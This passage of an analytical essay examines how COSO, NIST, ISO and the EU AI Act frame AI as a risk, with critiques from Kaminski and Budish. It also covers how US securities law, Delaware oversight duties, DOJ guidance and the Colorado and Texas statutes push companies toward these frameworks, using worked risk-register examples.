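COSO's next AI paper, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and is much more practical. Three of its five authors are professors, one works for the accounting firm EY and one for Meta. The paper builds on the 2013 edition of COSO's internal control framework rather than on the ERM framework. "Instead of creating a separate governance framework", it adapts the 2013 framework's five components and 17 principles, which cover matters such as board oversight, fraud risk and the reporting of deficiencies.

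They sort uses of generative AI into eight types by what the system does, because product names change too quickly. For each type, they go through the five components and suggest risks, controls and measurements. The table gives one of their examples and one of their controls for each type, both shortened.

| What the system does | Example | A suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts data | Takes details from customers' emails | A person checks extractions with low confidence scores |
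| Transforms data | Standardises product categories | Automated tests for every rule |
| Processes transactions | Matches invoices to purchase orders | No automatic posting below a tested confidence level |
| Runs multi-step tasks | Prepares a package of reconciled accounts | Simulation before a change in how work is routed |
| Makes forecasts and judgements | Predicts customer demand | Comparison of forecasts with results |
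| Monitors activity | Looks for signs of equipment failure | Two people approve changes to detection rules |
| Retrieves and summarises | Condenses a new privacy regulation | Citations that reviewers can trace |
| Works with people through chat | Writes code for a programmer to review | Checks before output enters official records |

The authors take the differences between generative AI and older software seriously. They tell companies to treat its outputs as claims that need checking, to update the risk register whenever a model or its configuration changes rather than once a year, and to consider whether a simpler technology would be enough. They also suggest using several models to check one another's outputs.

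The paper is most precise on financial reporting, where it draws a distinction that auditors can apply immediately. If AI matches accounting entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves them after looking only at the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI and must keep the same standard of evidence as for any other financial control, including a record of the model version. If an employee repeats the matching on a sample, the company is not relying on the AI and may need less evidence.

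The guidance covers AI agents in less detail. Its sample risks for multi-step tasks mostly concern how work is routed, such as sending a document to someone who should not approve it. It mentions agents with "excessive agency" in a passage on fraud. Its main list of risks no longer has an equivalent of the "societal stresses" of 2021, although a diagram borrowed from another framework includes social and environmental impacts. The guidance concludes that its approach, done well, turns generative AI "from an emerging risk into a well-governed asset".

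### Auditors and certificates

Meanwhile the professions were training people to do the work. The IIA (2024) updated its auditing framework to cover generative AI, tied it to the three lines model, and added a checklist for auditors new to the subject. It promises "reasonable assurance", the phrase COSO uses for internal control.

Privacy specialists also moved into AI governance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) began training people for a new credential, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, in 2023 and opened the exam the following March, according to IAPP (2024). When the association launched the course, its president, Trevor Hughes, said that the world needed "tens of thousands of professionals" to govern AI, as IAPP reported.

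The exam has 100 questions and no prerequisites, and covers the EU's AI Act and frameworks from ISO and the US standards institute NIST. By contrast, ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers its certificate in AI auditing only to people who already hold a qualification such as certified public accountant or certified internal auditor. This in effect reserves the certificate for existing auditors and accountants. The source for both sets of entry rules is Training Camp, an exam-preparation company.

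Figures on uptake are scarce, and an employee's certificate does not show what the employer does differently. Surveys suggest that practice lags behind the guidance. In the 2020 survey used in COSO's first AI paper, about 34% of companies using AI kept a formal inventory of it, and about 26% had a single executive responsible for its risks. In 2026 Deloitte cited a figure of 25% for organisations that had fully implemented an AI governance programme. The survey questions differed, so these figures do not show a trend.

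### Claiming a problem

The sociologist Andrew Abbott described the general mechanism in *The System of Professions* (1988). Professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a type of problem. They diagnose problems, reason about them and treat them. A profession whose knowledge is abstract enough can claim a new problem by describing it as a case of something it already treats. A priest may see heavy drinking as a sin, a police officer as an offence and a doctor as a disease, and each description leads to a different treatment.

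The risk professions describe AI as a threat to the company's objectives. They compare the threat's likelihood and impact with the company's risk appetite, and treat it with a control that an owner runs and an auditor checks. An engineer might instead describe AI as a system whose behaviour nobody can yet specify, and recommend more research before anyone uses it. COSO's concepts were abstract enough to cover AI with little change, and the mix of professions that Hayne and Free found behind its ERM framework provided a ready audience for this view of AI as a business risk.

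Abbott's theory fits the documents well, especially the IIA's warning about being left behind. It explains why a profession claims a problem as its own, but it doesn't show whether the claim is justified. Doctors, for example, may be right that heavy drinking is a medical problem.

Firms whose employees helped write COSO's publications on AI have a commercial interest in the subject. According to the biographies in COSO's 2021 paper, Brian Cassidy leads Deloitte's work on assurance for AI and algorithms, and his co-author Amy Park develops ideas into "potential new service offerings", including in AI. The paper advises companies without the necessary skills to hire experts or seek external advisers, and its example of sharing a risk is outsourcing work on AI models to specialist firms. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* summarises the 2026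 guidance and ends by describing the firm's AI offerings and listing people to contact. An EY employee helped write the same guidance, though in a personal capacity, and EY has an advisory page on it.

Individual professionals have an interest too. In Compliance Week, Jonny Frank and Michael Costa, partners at the consultancy StoneTurn, tell compliance officers that managing AI risk can make their function "indispensable" at a time of tight budgets. They say that "AI is not just another risk" because it affects every part of a company, but they recommend COSO's usual steps for managing it.

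These interests may have shaped the advice, but none of these documents proves it. The advice not to slow down on AI suits a firm that sells AI assurance, since a client that gives up AI has no use for the service. But COSO's definition of risk would probably have led any author to focus on consequences for the company. The 2026 paper, written mostly by professors, also kept the existing framework. The method may therefore explain more of the result than the wish to sell services, although that wish helps to explain why the firms offered to write and promote the guidance.

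The professions say companies needed something they could use at once. Staff were already using AI, often without permission, and a new framework would have taken years to write and teach. COSO's current chair, Lucia Wind, says the existing framework offers a "clear, proven structure", according to Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI*. Emett and colleagues say their templates can cut implementation time "from months to weeks". The IIA's president, Anthony Pugliese, says many organisations are still working out how to manage the risks (Lamb, 2026, *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*).

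This explanation is credible. A controller whose department has started using a chatbot to prepare the accounts needs instructions before the next audit, and COSO's are good. But the need for speed justifies a familiar method mainly for the uses that companies had already adopted, and does not show that the method suits future AI capabilities.

### A chatbot on the risk register

A small legal case shows how the method turns an AI failure into an entry in a risk register. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but the airline did not allow applications after travel and refused the refund.

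Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI.

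Suppose a second airline introduces a chatbot and adds this risk to its register. The frequencies and customer numbers are made up. About 500 customers a month ask about bereavement fares, and if the chatbot states the rule wrongly, 100 of them buy tickets because of it. Each claim costs the airline about C$800, roughly the same as Moffatt's. Air Canada took almost three months to admit that its chatbot's wording was misleading, so the second airline assumes that an error would last three months. That makes 300 claims, or C$240,000.

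On the airline's scale, an impact of 1 means a loss below C$10,000, 2 means up to C$100,000 and 3 means up to C$1 million. A likelihood of 4 means about once a year, and 3 means about once every three years. The board tolerates scores up to 9.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot can misstate a fare rule |
| Event | Customers rely on a wrong refund rule before staff notice it |
| Inherent score | Likelihood 4 × impact 3 = 12 |
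| Controls | The chatbot draws fare rules only from approved text; staff test it after every change and review a sample of conversations each week |
| Residual score | Likelihood 3 × impact 2 = 6 |
| Owner | Head of customer service, with authority to switch the chatbot off |

The weekly review reduces the impact because staff would find an error within about a week. By then, about 23 customers would have relied on it, at a cost of about C$18,000. The better source text and the tests reduce the likelihood. The score falls by half, but the expected loss falls from C$240,000 a year to about C$6,000, so the scores greatly understate the controls' effect.

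The exercise is still useful because it gives one person responsibility for the chatbot and makes the airline ask how long an error would last. The case also helps in choosing controls. The answer Moffatt received included a link to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The airline should not expect much legal protection from links, or perhaps from the disclaimers that COSO suggests for unverified output.

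The entry leaves out losses that customers never claim from the airline. The calculation assumed that everyone who was misled would claim, but Moffatt had to exchange emails with Air Canada for months and then go to a tribunal, and most people would probably give up sooner. If only one customer in ten claims, the airline pays C$24,000. The impact falls to 2 and the inherent score to 8, which is within the board's limit even without controls. Yet the other 270 customers would have lost C$650 each, or about C$175,000 in total. An airline that counts fair treatment of customers among its objectives can score the risk higher, but the calculation does not require it to.

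The likelihoods are also guesses until the airline has tested its own chatbot. The row covers only one kind of wrong answer, which the airline knew to include because another airline's chatbot had already given one. It does not cover the call-centre staff the chatbot may replace, other companies that use the same underlying model, or anything that model can do besides answering questions about fares. The airline can add a row for each of these if somebody thinks of it and sees a consequence for the airline.

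## How standards bodies wrote risk frameworks for AI

Accountants and consultants judged AI mostly by what the company could lose from it. Standards bodies write for a wider public, and their AI frameworks also cover harm to people outside the organisation. But these frameworks kept the method of enterprise risk management, which lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. European lawmakers started from product-safety law and so measured risk differently.

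### From an act of Congress to version 1.0

In the United States, Congress assigned the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", according to the text on govinfo, the federal publishing site. Congress had therefore chosen both risk management and voluntary use before NIST began drafting.

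NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023. To develop it, NIST asked the public for information, published a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops. According to IAPP, both drafts appeared in 2022, and the work took 15 months and drew comments from more than 240 interested parties.

NIST borrowed much of its vocabulary from ISO 31000, but did not tie risk to an organisation's objectives. It defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, and lists who or what may suffer them: individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet.

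NIST also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair. These can conflict. For example, a more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and NIST acknowledges that measuring such a trade-off does not determine how to resolve it.

### Govern, map, measure, manage

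The framework divides the work into four functions, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Suppose that a national delivery company wants an AI system to plan the routes of its 60,000 vans, whose drivers work for contractors. (The company and all its figures are made up.)

*Govern* covers arrangements that apply to all the company's AI systems. The company makes an executive responsible for AI risks, lists the route planner in an inventory, trains the relevant staff, and writes rules for dealing with the planner's supplier and for retiring the system safely.

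To *map* the risks, the company establishes what the planner is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect, including pedestrians and residents who will never use it. The company then estimates the likelihood and size of each effect from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and the views of outsiders. Reports from another firm show that tight schedules lead drivers to speed and take short cuts past schools. At this point the company should know enough to decide whether to go ahead.

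To *measure* the risks, the company runs a trial in two cities. Hard braking near schools is 30% more frequent than under the old planner. People who did not build the system help assess the results, and the company records anything it cannot measure, such as the loss of a quiet street.

Finally, the company has to *manage* the risks it has found. Besides the usual responses to a risk, NIST wants it to consider alternatives that do not use AI. The company keeps its vans off school streets at the start and end of the school day, which adds a few minutes to each route. Hard braking falls but is still 8% above the old level. The company documents the remaining risk, gives residents a way to complain, and keeps the old planner ready in case it has to switch the new one off.

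The framework leaves open whether 8% is acceptable. NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and that where no law or industry rule exists, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. This is understandable, since no single number could suit both a spam filter and a surgical robot. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop if, for example, severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. But the organisation itself judges whether it has reached that point. A bill from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) would have called for guidelines on setting reasonable risk tolerances for different uses of AI.

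Organisations may also pick only some of the subcategories, so two companies can both say they use NIST's framework and still manage AI risk in very different ways, as with COSO's. NIST left it to future evaluations to determine whether the framework makes AI more trustworthy.

### Additions and revisions

NIST supplements the framework with profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or setting. It released one for generative AI in July 2024, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. An unsigned online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the profile's 12 risks. They include confabulation (confident false statements), privacy, intellectual property, environmental impacts, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The profile thus lists help with building a weapon alongside copyright disputes,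 as a company's risk register might. NIST confined the list to risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

The main framework is under revision. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Executive Summary*. One of the 19 categories in version 1.0 is about workforce diversity, so the order affects more than a few words. It changes which harms the framework mentions, but not its method. NIST has also continued to add to the framework. It released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026 and has drafted a profile on cybersecurity, which National Law Review describes as building on both the AI framework and NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework.

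### The international standards

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, appeared in February 2023, within weeks of NIST's framework. It uses the structure and definition of risk from ISO 31000 and adds advice specific to AI. Its annexes suggest objectives, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and possible sources of risk, such as a high level of automation. An organisation cannot be certified for following it, because it contains no requirements.

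ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections through which an organisation controls its AI work. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can hire an independent certification body to audit it against the standard, as ISO does not issue certificates itself.

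The certificate belongs to the organisation and covers only the activities it submitted for audit. It does not certify a model or a product. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025, customers learned that auditors had found the required processes in place, but not how Claude behaves. An auditor visiting the delivery company would check that the company had assessed the route planner's effects and acted on the findings according to the company's own criteria. The 8% rise in hard braking would not by itself make the company lose its certificate.

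### What comes with the word "risk"

Lawmakers could have dealt with the harms of AI mainly through bans, licences or lawsuits. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, examines what follows from treating them as risks instead. Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, sees why lawmakers did so. In a short version of the argument, Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she notes that AI's harms tend to be widespread, hard to trace to a cause and sometimes still in the future, all of which makes them difficult to bring to court. But she argues that the choice is not neutral, and that lawmakers often fail to say which kind of risk regulation they mean. She distinguishes four:

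| Model | Origin | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | US federal agencies, 1960s to 1980s | Regulators measure a harm before they restrict it, usually weighing costs against benefits |
| Democratic oversight | The US National Environmental Policy Act | Those planning a project assess its effects and publish the result before they start, so that the public can debate it |
| Allocation of regulators' effort | Britain's Hampton Report of 2005 | A regulator scores firms or activities by risk and concentrates its inspections on the high scores |
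| Enterprise risk management | Companies' internal management | A company continually analyses and reduces its own risks, sometimes with encouragement from the law |

These models can interfere with one another. A company that has to publish its risk assessment may write a less candid one, so public oversight can weaken internal management. Conversely, a company can reassess a system for years without the public seeing any of the assessments. Kaminski shows that the term "impact assessment" can hide which model is meant. It may refer to a document for public debate, a condition that a company must satisfy for a regulator, or a private management tool, so people who ask for one kind may be disappointed to get another.

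Kaminski places NIST's framework under enterprise risk management (ERM). The framework builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which draws on ERM. This matters because of who bears the losses. A hacked company usually suffers a good deal itself, so self-interest gives it a strong reason to prevent attacks, even if that does not fully protect its customers. Self-interest is less effective at preventing many of the harms of AI, because they fall on people who neither own nor use it, such as the pedestrians in the delivery example.

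Kaminski also describes what she calls the "policy baggage" of risk regulation, the troubles it has brought with it from other fields:

- It tends to be "techno-correctionist", a term she takes from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Regulators try to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom ask whether anyone should use it at all.
- It works best on harms that people can count. A regulator can set a limit for a toxic chemical more easily than for an affront to dignity, so the second kind of harm may disappear from view.
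- It can disguise policy choices as technical ones. When US regulators had to convert the results of animal tests into limits for people, they settled on a factor of 100, which looked scientific but was largely a judgement.
- It usually provides no compensation for those who get hurt. Without lawsuits, lawmakers also lose a source of information about what goes wrong, and rules may go stale. If regulators keep revising them with the industry's help, the industry may capture the process.
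- It copes badly with dangers that nobody has foreseen.

Kaminski wants to keep risk regulation, partly because other legal tools also fit AI poorly. She suggests using more of the tools risk regulation already has and adding individual rights and liability. She doubts that companies will reduce risks to the public if no outsider can check their work.

NIST's text answers some of this criticism. It provides for deciding whether to proceed, considering alternatives without AI, and stopping. The charge of disguising policy as technique is harder to dismiss, and the White House's order supports it. Whether climate change counts as a harm of AI is a political question, but most readers will see the answer as an edit to a technical framework. The greatest weakness is that organizations decide for themselves whether to consult the people they affect. NIST recommends consulting affected communities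 "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the delivery company would decide whether it needs to hear from the people its vans endanger.

*AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) had made a related criticism two years earlier. It reviewed 35 prominent sets of AI principles and a few newer ones. Nearly a third made risk central, but none adequately explained how to define and measure it under uncertainty. Experts can try to calculate a risk, or the people concerned can discuss how serious it is and what they would accept. Budish prefers discussion because AI's greatest risks involve contested ideas such as fairness, and because the technology changes quickly and works differently in different places. He still expects engineers and lawmakers to prefer numbers, since ambiguous ideas are hard to write into code.

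NIST accepts qualitative methods and recommends involving people with different backgrounds, but it still asks for the likelihood and magnitude of each effect. Budish admits that discussion makes the outcome less predictable. In the delivery example, residents and the company might never agree on the 8%, and someone would still have to plan the next day's routes. Discussion would at least make it harder to present the company's choice as a measurement.

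### Europe's starting point

The EU built its AI Act on product-safety law, which requires manufacturers of things like toys, lifts and medical devices to show that a product meets safety requirements before selling it. Kaminski, writing about the draft Act, also traces it to the British practice of allocating regulators' effort by risk.

Budish describes the four groups of AI uses in the April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. The proposal banned some uses. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, needed risk management, documentation and an assessment of whether they met the rules. Systems such as chatbots had to meet transparency requirements, and the rest had no new obligations. The final Act of 2024 kept this structure and added rules for general-purpose models, which a code of practice explains in detail.

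NIST's framework is voluntary, although following it may give companies some legal protection. The EU's AI Act is binding, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, account for foreseeable misuse, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

Kaminski objected that the Act's categories impose heavy duties on one side of a line and almost none on the other. She also objected that the draft left much of the detail to private standards bodies, which would decide contested questions about rights. It is much harder to test whether a hiring system respects human dignity than whether a lift stops at the right floor.

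### Risk to whom

The most important difference between the two traditions is what they count as a loss. ISO 31000 measures risk against the organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which tells committees how to write safety into product standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The AI Act defines risk in almost the same words, and neither definition mentions the manufacturer's objectives.

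The route planner example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the company's vans seriously injured 25 pedestrians a year under the old planner, and injuries rise in proportion to hard braking. An 8% increase in hard braking would then cause two more serious injuries a year. The contractors' insurers pay the victims' claims, while the company pays about $50,000 per injury in legal and publicity expenses, or $100,000 a year for the two additional injuries. The company scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from one to five, and its board tolerates scores up to 9.

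| | Loss to the company's financial objectives | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5 (at least once a year) | 5 (at least once a year) |
| Impact | 1 (less than $1 million a year) | 5 (death or serious injury) |
| Score | 5 | 25 |
| Result | Within the board's limit | The highest possible score |

Neither Guide 51 nor ISO 31000 prescribes this arithmetic. But the hazard, the vans and the likelihood are the same in both columns, and only the meaning of "impact" has changed. The contractors' insurance, for example, transfers most of the financial risk away from the company but does not make the streets safer.

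A defender of ISO 31000 can reply that the company chose the wrong objectives, since the standard does not limit them to money. If the company aims to cause no additional serious injuries, the planner scores 25 under ISO 31000 too. This reply is reasonable, and an airline or a chemical company that cares about safety would probably set such an aim. But it makes the protection of outsiders depend on which objectives the organisation chooses.

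The frameworks differ in how far they push organisations to make that choice:

- ISO 31000 leaves the objectives to the organisation.
- ISO/IEC 23894 lists safety and fairness among the objectives an organisation might adopt.
- ISO/IEC 42001 goes further. A certified organisation must assess the possible consequences of its AI for individuals and societies as well as for itself, and take them into account in its risk assessment.
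- NIST includes harm to people and society in its definition of risk, and so asks organisations to assess it whatever their objectives are.

The delivery company therefore could not properly follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 if it filled in only the left-hand column. But it could fill in both columns and accept the 25, because under either text it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society. Those values are not a number either, and in practice legislators and standards committees have to interpret them, but the seller does not make the final decision.

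A better definition protects people only where a rule applies it. The route planner would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act if it also assigned work to drivers based on their behaviour. If it only planned routes, it would probably not be high-risk, and the company would have almost no obligations under the Act, even though the Act is meant to protect health and safety.

NIST's more recent advice on reporting moves back towards the company's point of view. In October 2026 it published a draft on fitting technology risks into enterprise risk management. The draft covers AI, under its new official name of "super intelligence", alongside privacy, supply chains and internet-connected devices. NIST's announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), says organisations should express these risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare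 them with other risks. A hospital's mission includes keeping people safe, but the delivery company could report two more seriously injured pedestrians to its board as a cost of $100,000 a year and a note about reputation.

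## Why the law pushed companies to adopt these frameworks

NIST's framework and ISO's standards are voluntary, but company lawyers recommend them because several kinds of US law reward a company that can show how it manages its risks. Securities law governs what listed companies tell investors, and Delaware law what directors must oversee. Federal prosecutors consider a company's risk management when deciding how to treat it after an offence. Some states also offer a legal defence to companies that follow a recognised framework.

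### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the SEC. Its risk factors section must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. The legal test is materiality, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would probably consider the risk important. The SEC has no disclosure rules specific to AI, according to *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) in The Pomerantz Monitor, the newsletter of a law firm that sues companies for investors. Each company therefore decides for itself whether AI is a material risk.

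Companies have an incentive to disclose a risk, because leaving it out may lead to a lawsuit and including it takes only a paragraph. Federal law also gives companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, provided they published meaningful warnings with the forecasts.

The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in the filings available by mid-August 2025. Its later count put the 2025 figure at 83% (PR Newswire, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026). Smaller companies mention AI less often. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies and found AI among the risk factors of 4% of companies for 2020 and 43% for 2024. About a quarter of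 all companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. Some of these may fear hackers or competitors who use AI, and others may just be careful.

The same researchers read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, such as new regulation, and 8 on competition. Another 5 covered harms of wider social concern, such as fraud, privacy breaches and biased systems, and 2 covered reputation. By contrast, *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) reports that the Conference Board found reputation to be the main worry. The difference is probably mostly in the labels, since the Conference Board counted privacy, bias and false outputs as reputational risks.

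None of the 50 companies, which included Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, job losses or environmental harm. This doesn't show that they ignore these dangers. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks to themselves and their investors, so a lawyer drafting the section has little reason to include harm to others.

Many of the passages are also vague. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI in annual reports, classes a passage as boilerplate if it would fit equally well in the report of any other company that mentions adopting AI, such as "AI poses risks to our business that we continue to monitor." It rates a passage higher if it names a type of risk, and higher still if it also describes what the company is doing about it. By this test, Meta's warning of "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" is close to boilerplate.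 A Blackstone infrastructure fund was more informative, admitting that neither its sponsor nor the companies it invests in can fully validate how AI turns inputs into outputs. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found boilerplate in every group of companies, but did not measure how much there was. The steep rise in the counts may therefore reflect how lawyers draft these reports more than how closely managers have studied AI.

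Boilerplate risk disclosures can also lead to lawsuits. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet partly because it had described a risk as something that could happen when, according to the investors, it already had. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) predicts that the new AI passages will attract lawsuits too. The lawyer who drafts these disclosures therefore needs to know which AI systems the company uses and what has gone wrong with them. An inventory and a risk register supply that information, which is one reason to keep them even though securities law mentions neither.

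### What directors must oversee

Most of the largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts decide what their directors owe to shareholders. The main case on oversight concerned Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued, and in 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them.

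The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Shareholders seldom won under this test, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the court let them proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for discussing food safety, although it was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Two years later, a Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

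Both cases depended largely on what the boards' records contained or lacked. Shareholders can demand certain records before they sue, and a 2025 amendment largely limits these to formal records, such as minutes and the papers directors received. A board that puts AI on the agenda every quarter, receives a report and records the discussion in its minutes therefore creates useful evidence for its defence.

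But the duty is narrower than the advice based on it. Delaware judges apply it mainly to breaches of law and are reluctant to apply it to bad business judgements. In 2009 a court dismissed most of the claims against Citigroup's directors over subprime mortgages, because failing to predict a business risk does not breach this duty. If a company treats AI as an ordinary business risk, its directors face little risk of personal liability for misjudging it. Their risk is greater if AI could lead the company to break a law central to its business, for example if a health insurer used AI to reject valid claims.

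The test also requires boards to have a system of oversight but does not require directors to have expertise. From 2021 to 2025, the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% to 2.7%, according to PR Newswire. A board without an AI expert can still satisfy Delaware law by receiving regular reports and responding to warnings in them.

### What prosecutors ask

A US company can be criminally liable for what its employees do, and prosecutors have wide discretion over whether to charge it. They consider its compliance programme when they decide whether to prosecute, what penalty to seek and whether to require an outside monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three basic questions to ask: whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and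 authority, and whether it works in practice.

The Justice Department first published its guidance on evaluating corporate compliance programs in 2017 and added AI on 23 September 2024, according to Pillsbury's *DOJ Debuts Updates to Its Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. Nicole Argentieri, then head of the department's Criminal Division, said prosecutors would look at how companies manage AI risk "both in their business and in their compliance programs", as Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program* (2024) reported. The new questions include how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, and whether it manages AI risk as part of its wider enterprise risk management, which the guidance mentions by name.

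Suppose a manufacturer uses AI to screen payments to foreign agents, and the system misses a series of bribes. Prosecutors would want to know who tested the system, how many payments a person also checked, and what the company did when the first errors appeared. The most useful document would be a risk assessment the company wrote before the bribes and revised afterwards.

Baker Botts' *DOJ Releases AI-Related Compliance Guidance* points out that the guidance does not have the force of law. The guidance also sets no fixed standard, since prosecutors judge each case individually. But a company that can't show prosecutors any evidence of compliance work has little to negotiate with.

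### Colorado's defence, and its repeal

The Colorado General Assembly went further and wrote the frameworks into a statute, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The law covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Companies using such systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination.

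They also had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework, as well as their size and the systems they used. A company that met this and its other duties under the same section was presumed to have taken reasonable care, although the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

The act also offered a defence to a company that discovered a violation, cured it and otherwise complied with a framework. Lawmakers had listed NIST and ISO as alternatives for the programme but joined them with "and" for the defence, so a company relying on these two might have needed to comply with both. Neither the presumption nor the defence applied to claims under other laws, such as a rejected applicant's discrimination suit.

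In return, most companies would have had to assess each system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of a major change. The attorney general could have demanded the assessments and the risk policy, but the public could not have obtained them from the state under its open records law.

None of this took effect. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November.

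The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires a company to tell people that it uses AI in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the AI's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person with the power to change the outcome. It must keep records for three years to show that it complied. Lawmakers dropped the duty of care, the risk management programme, the impact assessments and the framework defence. The privacy group EPIC objected that they had removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

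The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt the detailed rules. On 26 October, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final version only shortly before it applied. Crenshaw also noted that the attorney general's office's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding. Enforcement may be light anyway, since lawmakers set aside $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would take 0.4 of an additional full-time post.

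### What Texas offers

Texas still gives a legal defence to companies that follow one of these frameworks. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits several uses of AI, most of them only when the company intends the harm. For example, a company may not use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse result for one group does not by itself prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce these prohibitions, after giving the company 60 days to cure a violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus daily penalties if it continues.

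A company is not liable if it discovers a violation in one of several ways, such as through feedback or testing. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Under this wording, adopting NIST's framework is not a defence unless the company also found the violation, and a company that found it through testing or feedback needs no framework.

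Law firms describe the provision differently. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* gives the narrow reading. Greenberg Traurig and Baker Botts list substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a complete defence, and Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* is worded loosely enough to suggest the same. The statute's sentence is clumsy, but the narrow reading fits it better because it mentions the framework only as a condition on internal reviews.

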